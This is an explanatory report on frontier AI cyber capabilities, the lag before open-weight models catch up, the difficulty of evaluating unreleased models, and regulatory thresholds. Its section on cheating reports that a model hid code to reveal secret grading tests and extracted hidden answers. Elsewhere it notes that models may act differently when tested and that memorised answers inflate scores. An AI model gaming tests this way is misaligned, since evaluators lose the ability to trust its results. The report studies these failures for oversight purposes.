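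One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%, so it doesn't establish whether Kimi K3 was worse than Mythos Preview or as good. Average progress is more informative. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, well short of Mythos Preview's 22 and about level with Opus 4.6, which was five months older. On this measure, Kimi K3 was as far behind as AISI's range would suggest, and it completed the attack partly through luck, since it had ten attempts.

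Kimi K3 did poorly on a second test, ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University. The test gives a model 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript and tracks how far it gets towards a working attack. The highest level is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 never reached that level. The best American models, which the institutes ran with safeguards off, reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

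GLM-5.3 came much closer a month later. Anthropic ran it on ExploitBench, and it built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. That difference is well within chance. On one of Anthropic's in-house tests, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of 100 tasks, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in none. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, recall that Anthropic expected in April that Mythos Preview's abilities would spread, and write of comparable models: "those models have now arrived." If we date that arrival to the release of the weights at the end of August, it took a little under five months.

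Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial reason to stress the dangers of a rival model that anyone can download, but it is unlikely to have invented the news that this model had caught up with its own. In a more neutral test, Irregular, a company that tests the hacking skills of AI models, put GLM-5.3 through 13 attack scenarios, and the model completed three of them at least once. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's strongest result for any open-weight model. Irregular had seen the same progression in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

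By mid-October, no open model had matched Mythos on Epoch's cyber index, which combines many tests. Barry estimates that GLM-5.3, the top open model at the time, was level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release in August gives January or February, before Mythos was announced.

So one open-weight model had once done what Mythos Preview did on AISI's test before the predicted period began, and another had equalled it on ExploitBench within that period. Neither result shows that an open model was as good as Mythos Preview at hacking in general, and Epoch's index suggests that GLM-5.3 was not. Defenders should care about the earlier dates, because an attacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once.

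### On the trend or above it

A restricted model is a better guide to the future if it continues a known trend, because the trend helps predict when the next step will come. For cyber skills, AISI said that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had "substantially exceeded" its earlier projections. The Decoder adds that it was unclear whether they marked a new trend or a one-time jump. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often disputes AI companies' claims, responded to the excitement about Mythos by saying it was "not actually far off trend".

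Both can be right because they may describe different trends. GPT-5.5, one of the two models that surprised AISI, was above the trend in one field but roughly on it overall. On Epoch AI's general index, it scored 158.2 in the May data, and GPT-5, released eight and a half months earlier, scored 150. At 14 to 15 points a year, scores would have risen about 10 points in that time, so GPT-5.5's gain of 8 was ordinary, or even a little slow.

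Mythos Preview also seems to follow the existing trend on software tasks. Adding it to METR's data barely changed the doubling time that AISI calculated, whereas a model that broke the trend would have changed it more.

Mythos Preview's jump in cyber capability looks real. Epoch AI built its cyber index partly to settle whether people had overhyped the model, and concluded that it was unambiguously a big advance in exploiting flaws in code. Many of the benchmarks first used to compare it with GPT-5.5 were too easy to show the difference, but newer ones such as ExploitBench showed it. Epoch estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and that GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

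A deviation of seven months is small over a decade of AI progress. But a security team that expects four to seven months' notice before an ability reaches everyone would get no notice if the ability arrived seven months early.

Two models are too few to tell whether the faster pace will last. After a one-time jump, later models would improve at the old rate from a higher starting point, and forecasters could move the old trend line up. The gap above that line would keep growing if the models instead mark the start of a faster trend. Forecasts for the next few months would be similar in both cases, but forecasts for 2028 would be very different.

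### What a developer gives up by holding a model back

Outsiders often treat a company's decision to restrict a model as evidence of the model's capabilities. A company that withholds its best product gives up revenue, and people tend to believe claims that would be expensive to fake. Anthropic gave up general sales of Mythos Preview and subsidised its partners' use of it. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's skill at combining flaws into complete attacks as a primary reason for the limited release.

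But the company also benefits from restricting a model. A model too dangerous to sell gets publicity that advertising can't buy, and it may impress investors or earn the goodwill of officials who want early access. The restriction may also cost the company little. If it lacks the chips to serve every customer, it loses little by serving only a few, and a two-month delay mostly postpones revenue.

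Z.ai lost almost nothing by its two-week delay, and gained an article whose headline called the model nearly as good at hacking as American AI. The delay was therefore almost worthless as a signal of the model's abilities. But tests by Anthropic and Irregular, and a September CAISI assessment that ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for cyber skills, showed that the claim behind the delay was largely correct.

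Independent tests are the best way to tell a model's abilities from publicity, and AISI tested Mythos Preview within weeks. It also helps to look at what a developer does not claim. Anthropic rated the model's chemical and biological risk as low, whereas a company interested only in attention could have called it alarming in every field.

Effects outside the company are harder to stage. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described a spike in disclosures of software flaws after Mythos as a sign that AI was finding vulnerabilities at scale. We would expect such a spike if the model were as good as Anthropic said. However, Glasswing also gave dozens of organisations free credits and a reason to search, so some of the rise may reflect the extra effort. A better test would compare how many serious flaws the same teams found per week of work with Mythos Preview and with an older model.

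Also, a restriction is evidence of a model's ability only if the model was restricted because of that ability. GPT-5.6 Sol had a limited preview because the government asked for one, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved. By November, even the Mythos label was less informative, because Opus 5.5, which was on general sale, had nearly the same cyber skills, though safeguards limited their use.

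### Forecasts that used the lag

During the year, officials used the restricted models to predict when open models would catch up. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that on 4 June Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, said open models might be only five to seven months behind the leading systems. The article warned that open models could soon have cyber abilities similar to those of Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber. Counted from the Mythos announcement, Strait's estimate implies that open models would match Mythos between September and November. Kimi K3's single success and GLM-5.3's ExploitBench result both came earlier than that, but his estimate looks about right on Epoch's broader index.

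In July AISI concluded that defenders have a short time to prepare before today's frontier abilities may become available without the same safeguards. Glasswing gave its partners time to prepare, but finding a flaw protects no one until the software's maintainers fix it and users install the fix.

A test of GLM-5.3 has already shown how that delay can do harm. Epoch AI's researchers gave the model security fixes that Mozilla had published in Firefox's code but had not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each, according to a 29 October report in Epoch AI's collection. Each exploit needed only one click from the victim. Because the flaws were in a real browser, the result is stronger evidence of a usable skill than a score on a simulated network.

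### Where the forecast breaks down

The lag for cyber skills may not apply to other abilities, and AISI says readers should not extend its findings to them. Epoch AI found open models about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. We cannot tell from these figures when an open-weight model will produce mathematics like the manuscripts that OpenAI published in October.

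Even within cybersecurity, one test can be badly misleading. Kimi K3 joined the leaders on "The Last Ones" in July, but it could not complete a single exploit on ExploitBench. Memorised test material can also inflate scores. To test GLM-5.3, Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. According to Help Net Security, memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that has memorised the original program can spot the planted change more easily, but it would not have this help with private software. Irregular had also seen closed models use memorised code, so the scores of both leaders and followers may be inflated.

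Some results need only a small computing budget. AISI allowed 100 million tokens for each attempt on "The Last Ones", and that many tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker model. Criminals can afford those amounts, but far fewer people could pay for OpenAI's $1.2 million search of the Linux kernel, so an open model with the same skill would not immediately put that result within everyone's reach. Prices tend to fall, though, and Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year.

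Safeguards may also stay in place indefinitely. Anthropic was still blocking the strongest cyber abilities in Fable 5.2, five months after Fable 5. If that continues, ordinary customers will never get those abilities from Anthropic, however old the model becomes. They would get them instead from open-weight models, which come from a handful of companies. Those companies could stop publishing their weights at any time, or their government could stop them.

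## Why is it hard to know what unreleased models can do?

Every comparison between restricted and open models covers only models that someone outside the developer has tested, and the strongest may not be among them. Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 and had not released them by early November. METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons, spent eleven weeks reviewing research inside the company but could name them only as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Most outsiders cannot access such models, and the few who can may still badly misjudge what the models can do.

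### What the rules on internal models leave out

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how four sets of rules treated internally deployed models as of January 2026: the EU's AI Act with its code of practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and a US Senate bill known as AIREA.

When a company sells a model, users complain about it, researchers probe it, and journalists and rivals compare it with other products. Regulators can follow this without asking the company. An internal model gets no such public scrutiny, and it often has fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the product, such as being able to change experimental code or start training runs. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and with medicines, where companies must submit their trial plans before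 testing begins.

Kwon and Casper found that it is often unclear whether the rules apply to unreleased models. AIREA would forbid a company to deploy a model without complying with a government evaluation programme, but it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, so the ban would not cover a model used only internally. The California and New York laws do mention internal use, but they attach some duties to models that a company uses "extensively", which they don't define. Kwon and Casper think the EU's act covers most working internal models, but this relies on an indirect reading of the act, and nobody has tested how far that reading extends.

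The rules are also written for products that come in versions. Suppose a company assesses an internal model in January, then retrains it a little every day through February and connects it to new tools. By March the model may be much more capable, though no single change was big enough to require a new assessment. In the EU, California and New York, the developer largely decides which changes are big enough.

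Regulators also cannot ask about a model they don't know exists. AIREA would let officials demand code, training data and weights, but only from companies they had already identified. New York's law requires large developers to register, so officials know who the developers are but not which models they run. Some laws require companies to send regulators summaries of the risks from internal use, but provide no independent way to check those summaries.

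Kwon and Casper analyzed the texts of laws that were new or not yet in force, and they do not show that any company has exploited these loopholes. Legislators could close some of them with better drafting, for example by tying duties to what a model does inside the company or to how much computing power the company uses to run it. But even with a perfect definition of internal use, a regulator would learn of a model only when its developer or an employee disclosed it.

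### Will companies keep their best models inside?

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them gave a clear answer about whether companies would release models that can do AI research. Ten expected companies to keep such models internal, and four expected a public release. The other six thought it would depend on the company or on government intervention, or expected something in between, such as selling a weaker version.

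The most common reason participants gave for expecting secrecy was that a company would not want to speed up its competitors. Many also pointed to scarce computing power, since chips that serve customers cannot run research at the same time. But ten participants cited money as a reason not to keep models secret. A startup founder said the labs need to raise another $20 billion every year and show investors growing revenue, which makes it expensive to hold a model back.

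The sample is small and may lean towards people who take the subject seriously, because only 25 of the 182 researchers invited agreed to take part. The interviews also predate all the restricted releases of 2026. Events since then are consistent with both camps' views. Anthropic and OpenAI each kept very strong models internal for weeks or months, then sold a version of several of them. If that continues, the public will usually see a top model eventually, and the main question is how much happens before then.

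Participants who spoke of "internal" models generally meant models hidden from the public, but not necessarily from governments. A government could therefore know a lot about these models if the company tells it.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, April 2026) sets out questions companies should answer about the models they use internally, covering capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. It includes any model that does sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can buy the same model.

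On capabilities, companies would report how their internal models relate to their public ones, how the internal models score on a few benchmarks of AI research, and what share of the computing used to run models internally goes to those models. On usage, they would report which tasks the models do, how long the models work without human steering, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. On safety mitigations, they would report which monitoring is in place and whether they have tried to defeat it. On governance, they would report who has access, which uses they forbid, and what they would do about worrying behaviour.

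Charnock and colleagues prioritize four of the questions because answering them would bring large benefits with little burden on the company. One is how far internal models' abilities differ from those of public models, for example because of a jump in cyber skills. A truthful answer every 90 days, the interval they propose, would be more useful for tracking the ceiling than all the other answers together. They suggest publishing a summary and giving the sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators.

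Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders could hardly verify such reports, but argue that companies have only weak incentives to mislead because a written record could be held against them later. The record can be used that way only if someone later learns the facts, and a company can also mislead readers without writing anything false.

### What outsiders can infer

Without such reports, outsiders rely on indirect evidence. System cards are the most detailed source, but they are usually published at release and cover the released model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is dated 9 July, about two weeks after selected partners began using GPT-5.6 Sol. It rates the model "High" for cyber and biological risk and below "High" for improving AI itself. The Hugging Face break-in revealed that OpenAI already had a more capable model that month, which a GPT-5.6 card would not be expected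 to cover.

Staff impressions are a poor measure of what internal models can do, even though staff know those models best. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic employees who used the company's strongest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's speed-up does not carry over to the whole company. METR itself estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its sample size and how it framed its questions.

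Published results, such as OpenAI's mathematical proofs, leave out the failures and cover only the fields in which a company wants to publish.

Outsiders can also estimate a company's computing power from its data centres and chip purchases, and then guess how capable its next models will be. This works as long as progress depends mainly on computing power, but someone relying on it alone would have missed the recent acceleration at Anthropic. METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing used for training. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in the research, though with much uncertainty.

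Incidents show what models do on real systems, where nobody designed the task to be solvable, but they come to light by accident and often late. One incident involved access in June 2026 to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew of it in August and reported it to Australia's government on 10 September. The government therefore heard from the company ten to fourteen weeks after the access, and at least ten days, possibly as many as forty, after OpenAI knew. METR's time horizons are doubling about every four months, so a government that hears of an incident after ten weeks is learning about models that are more than half a doubling out of date.

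### Access without the right to publish

A few outsiders get to see internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write before they answer. METR was looking for signs that AI agents might act against their developers' intentions, rather than measuring the agents' capabilities.

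METR's later work at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, came closer to measuring the ceiling. Anthropic shared data on training and computing, as well as results from unreleased models, and METR interviewed staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

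Part of the evidence was a benchmark index that Anthropic maintains. METR estimated that progress on that index since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The public system card for another model, Haiku 5.5, had given 1.7, and METR said its figure was higher because it included unreleased models. thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and no other change of pace, but that the internal models rule this out. The two figures alone are less decisive, since 1.7 lies well inside METR's interval.

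Readers can't settle the matter because they can't see most of the key evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say where they depended on redacted material. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he said that publishing the causes of the speed-up in Anthropic's R&D would show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

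That is a serious reason to redact, but the redactions do more harm than they would if the evidence had been clear-cut. METR says much of the hidden material had several plausible interpretations, so another team might have read it differently, but no other team can examine it.

The public version of Anthropic's August risk report told readers less than the private one about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In the public version, Anthropic said the speedup had not yet reached a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which METR read. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true value could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more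 informative.

The public sentence was consistent with the company's estimate, but it did not show how close the estimate was to the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Contracts can limit publication too. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the resulting post. METR (2026) says that it changed none of its conclusions in response, but that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. It warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

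### When the hard tasks run out

The GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation ran into trouble even though METR had the model, a version without safeguards and OpenAI's help with the setup. Part of the reason lies in how METR calculates a time horizon. It gives the model six attempts at each task and fits a curve to the results, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. In simplified form, the curve is

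P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

If b is 1, the curve predicts that a model with a 20-hour horizon will succeed on 91% of two-hour tasks and a model with a 60-hour horizon on 97%, rates that are hard to tell apart. On 16-hour tasks, it predicts 56% and 79%. A tester therefore needs many long tasks to see which model is better.

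METR's suite has few long tasks. Of its 228 tasks, 31 take people eight hours or longer, only 5 take 16 hours or more, and none takes more than 30 (METR, 2026). Running a model on the same tasks repeatedly helps less than we might expect, because a model often solves a given task every time or never. On tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. METR therefore warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and the best models passed that point in the spring.

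The choice of curve adds to the error. In March, METR (2026) estimated that other reasonable curves would lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and could double their 80% horizons. Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. In January, METR (2026) reported that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. If that ratio still held, a model with a 16-hour horizon for software would have a horizon of 10 to 24 minutes for this kind of computer use.

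METR updated its tests on 20 November. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new suite includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

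The models did much worse where success depended on judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tests of judgment are slower and harder to repeat than coding tests because people have to grade a research proposal, while a program can check whether code runs.

Even the standard evaluation takes one to two weeks, and METR has limited capacity. It publishes a model's time horizon only once the model is public and METR is confident in the number, and it warns that its chart is not a complete record of the most capable models. For a time, the chart had no figure for GPT-5.5, though it was among the most capable models on the market.

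### Cheating, and the software around the model

The main difficulty in testing GPT-5.6 Sol was cheating, by which METR means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a forbidden method instead of solving the task as intended. In one case, the model hid code in an early submission that revealed the secret tests used to grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup.

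METR estimated a 50% time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours, when it counted cheating as failure, as it normally does. The estimate rose to more than 270 hours when it counted the same attempts as successes. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, and 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. The interval was so wide because the model had cheated on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust.

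No way of scoring test runs in which a model cheats is clearly right. Counting every cheat as a failure can understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheats as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. For a government worried about hacking, though, finding and exploiting a bug in the test environment is itself a relevant skill.

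Scores also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to a task, gives it tools and manages what it remembers. The ARC Prize Foundation's benchmark ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation published two scores for Astra on the same day. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context, the material it can draw on at each step.

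The foundation uses the 62.7% score to compare models because the standard harness favours no developer. The 99.9% that Astra scored with software built to suit it is a better guide to its ceiling. An outside tester who gets an unreleased model without its developer's software could therefore report a score far below what the company's own staff see.

Models may also behave differently when they detect that someone is testing them.

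### How much ten attempts can tell

Long tests are expensive and slow, so testers often run them only a few times, which leaves more to chance. In UK AISI's tests, Mythos Preview took over the simulated company network in three of ten attempts, and the newer checkpoint did so in six. We can calculate how much chance could have affected these results.

By the usual method, three successes in ten attempts are compatible with any true success rate from about 7% to about 65%. At the lower limit, three or more successes would happen 2.5% of the time, and at the upper limit, three or fewer would happen 2.5% of the time.

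If the true success rate is p, the chance of failing ten times in a row is (1 − p)^10. Setting this to 5% gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. This is a one-sided upper bound, because the rate cannot be below zero.

| Result | True success rates compatible with it |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 26% |
| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| 30 of 100 | 21% to 40% |
| 60 of 100 | 50% to 70% |

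The ranges for three and six successes overlap widely. If two equally good checkpoints had nine successes between them, their counts would differ by at least three about 37% of the time. With a hundred attempts each, the ranges for the same success rates would not overlap.

Ten failures in a row are even easier to misread, because a model with a true success rate of 20% would fail all ten attempts about one time in nine. A tester might then report that it cannot do the task. Each attempt cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, so a hundred would cost about $8,500, but a tester with only a short window before a model's release may run out of time before money.

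### What a lower bound can justify

Tests of frontier models are still useful, because a score is a lower bound on what the model can do, and a lower bound is often enough to act on.

Even if the true success rate behind the three successes in ten is only 7%, the most cautious reading, an attacker who could make 50 independent attempts would have about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. A company with a small, weakly defended network doesn't need to know whether the true rate is 7% or 65% before it patches its systems. Anthropic likewise didn't need a precise figure to see that maintainers of critical software should get Mythos Preview before the public.

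The bound applies only to the kind of task tested. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that figures from inside OpenAI and Google show models handling much shorter tasks in real research than METR's chart suggests, and that the gap is growing. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most real work, and it found that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. So a model with a 16-hour horizon on software tasks may not be able to do 16 hours of an engineer's ordinary work. A model can also score too high by cheating or using memorised answers, so testers have to read through what it did.

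Lower bounds are much less useful for showing that a model is safe to release, because that requires evidence of what the model cannot do. METR did judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research, and that it could not fully automate AI research. But METR's own measurement had failed, so it relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which came from OpenAI.

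## What kinds of threshold can trigger government attention?

Testing a frontier model closely takes weeks and usually requires the developer's help, so governments need a simpler way to choose which models to test. Laws and company policies use thresholds based on five things: the amount of computing used to train a model, its measured abilities, the harm it could cause, the size of the company, and a decision by an official body. Most laws combine two or more of these.

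### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53 sets a threshold ten times higher, defining a frontier model as a broadly trained model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to the National Law Review. According to the bill tracker PolicyRisk, this count includes fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model after its main training run.

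Developers can estimate the number before they start. For a model that uses all its parameters on every token, a common rule of thumb is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is over the EU's threshold but under California's. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which exceeds both. Any later training would add to these totals.

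The EU act relies on this kind of planning. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the act's recitals, the explanatory text at its start, state that providers should know before they finish a model whether it will exceed the threshold. California's law covers anyone who has "trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", as quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), so a developer can come under it on the day training begins.

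In the EU, a model above the threshold is only presumed to pose systemic risk. A developer may contest this by using evidence of the model's capabilities to show that it poses none (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). The European Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. California's threshold is a hard boundary, so a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations falls outside the law however capable it is.

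### The dispute over compute thresholds

Training-compute thresholds predate both laws. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Supporters of compute thresholds value them because a developer knows how much compute a training run will use before it ends, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. Large training runs are also hard to hide. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a rough figure for a 2023 data-centre chip, a run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy 30,000 chips for about 96 days. An official could ask a company about such a run months before anyone could measure the resulting model's hacking ability.

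Critics say that training compute is a poor measure of danger and gets worse every year, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less compute. Pinsent Masons discusses the Chinese company DeepSeek as a challenge to the EU's threshold. DeepSeek reports that its V3 model, released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. From these figures, the rule of thumb gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the EU's threshold.

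If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations in 2025 would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ in 2027, well under California's threshold. A little over three years after 2025, a developer could reach the same ability without exceeding the EU's threshold either.

Developers can also get more from a trained model by giving it more computing time on each problem. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, noted that advances in reasoning "can unlock new capabilities without as much training". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the model attacked a web browser for 29 hours before its first success, with up to 64 AI helpers sharing the work. None of that computing counts towards either legal threshold.

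The recent acceleration at Anthropic, which METR did not attribute to faster growth in training compute, also supports the critics. But to be useful, a threshold only needs to cover the developers whose models deserve a closer look, not rank models by danger. If it also covers a few others, the main drawback is some extra paperwork. A threshold fails when developers learn to reach dangerous abilities while staying below it and nobody lowers it.

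The EU can lower its threshold more easily than California can. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes 10²⁵ as the threshold the act "initially" lays down, and the act's text, reproduced by activeMind.legal, lets the Commission amend that figure. An earlier version of SB 53 let California's Attorney General adjust which developers the law covers. Legislators removed that power, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). The state's technology department now recommends changes every year, but the legislature has to pass them.

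### Harm, revenue and official designation

SB 53 also defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition includes risks from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025), so a model that never leaves the company can pose such a risk.

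The definition sets out which dangers covered developers should look for, but it does not select models. It specifies the size of the harm but gives no number for its probability. One assessor might put the chance of a disaster at one in a thousand and another at one in a million, and no measurement would settle which was right. Harm is therefore difficult to use as a trigger on its own, though Anthropic has drafted a bill with such a trigger.

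State laws use revenue to spare smaller companies. In California, the heaviest duties fall on frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Legislators raised the figure from $100 million during debate on the bill. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee notes that developers that meet only the compute test have lighter duties. A new company with billions from investors and almost no sales could therefore train a model as strong as Astra and still have only the lighter duties.

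An official body can also decide model by model. The European Commission's *Article 51* explains that the Commission may designate a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of cyber ability. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), rules out using this voluntary scheme to create a licensing requirement.

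### The developers' own levels

The EU act refers to measured capability but sets no score that a model has to reach. The most detailed capability thresholds are in the developers' own policies. OpenAI has two levels in each of three areas:

| Area | "High" | "Critical" |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps someone with basic technical training create a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention |
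| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

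When a model reaches High, OpenAI must have strong safeguards in place before releasing it. When a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. Under the 2025 policy, OpenAI must also halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be enough for a Critical model.

Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. Its threshold for AI research is a sustained doubling in the speed of AI progress. Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could do severe harm if the company added no protections.

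The companies' thresholds differ. A twofold speed-up, roughly what METR estimated at Anthropic this autumn, would be near Anthropic's threshold but far from the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's Critical level, even allowing for their different baselines. OpenAI also designed its levels around "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A cyberattack that caused $10 billion in damage would count as a catastrophe under California law but fall well short of OpenAI's definition.

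Companies can rewrite these levels. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, but now might release even a "critical" one if a rival had already released something similar. On 18 August 2026, while OpenAI was still assessing Astra, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was revising the framework again. OpenAI has good reason to revise it, since most of the text dates from 2023, when no model was close to Critical. But outsiders can rely less on a threshold if the company can move it when a model reaches it.

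### When a developer "cannot rule out" a level

On 7 August OpenAI announced only that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, and it immediately tightened its controls. This wording suits tests that give only a lower bound on a model's ability.

Adding unnecessary safeguards and omitting necessary ones also have different costs. Let C be the cost of the safeguards, H the cost of the harm they would prevent if the model has the dangerous ability, and p the probability that it does. Adding the safeguards is worthwhile when pH > C, or p > C/H. If the harm would cost a hundred times as much as the safeguards, a developer should add them once p exceeds 1%, long before the evidence is conclusive.

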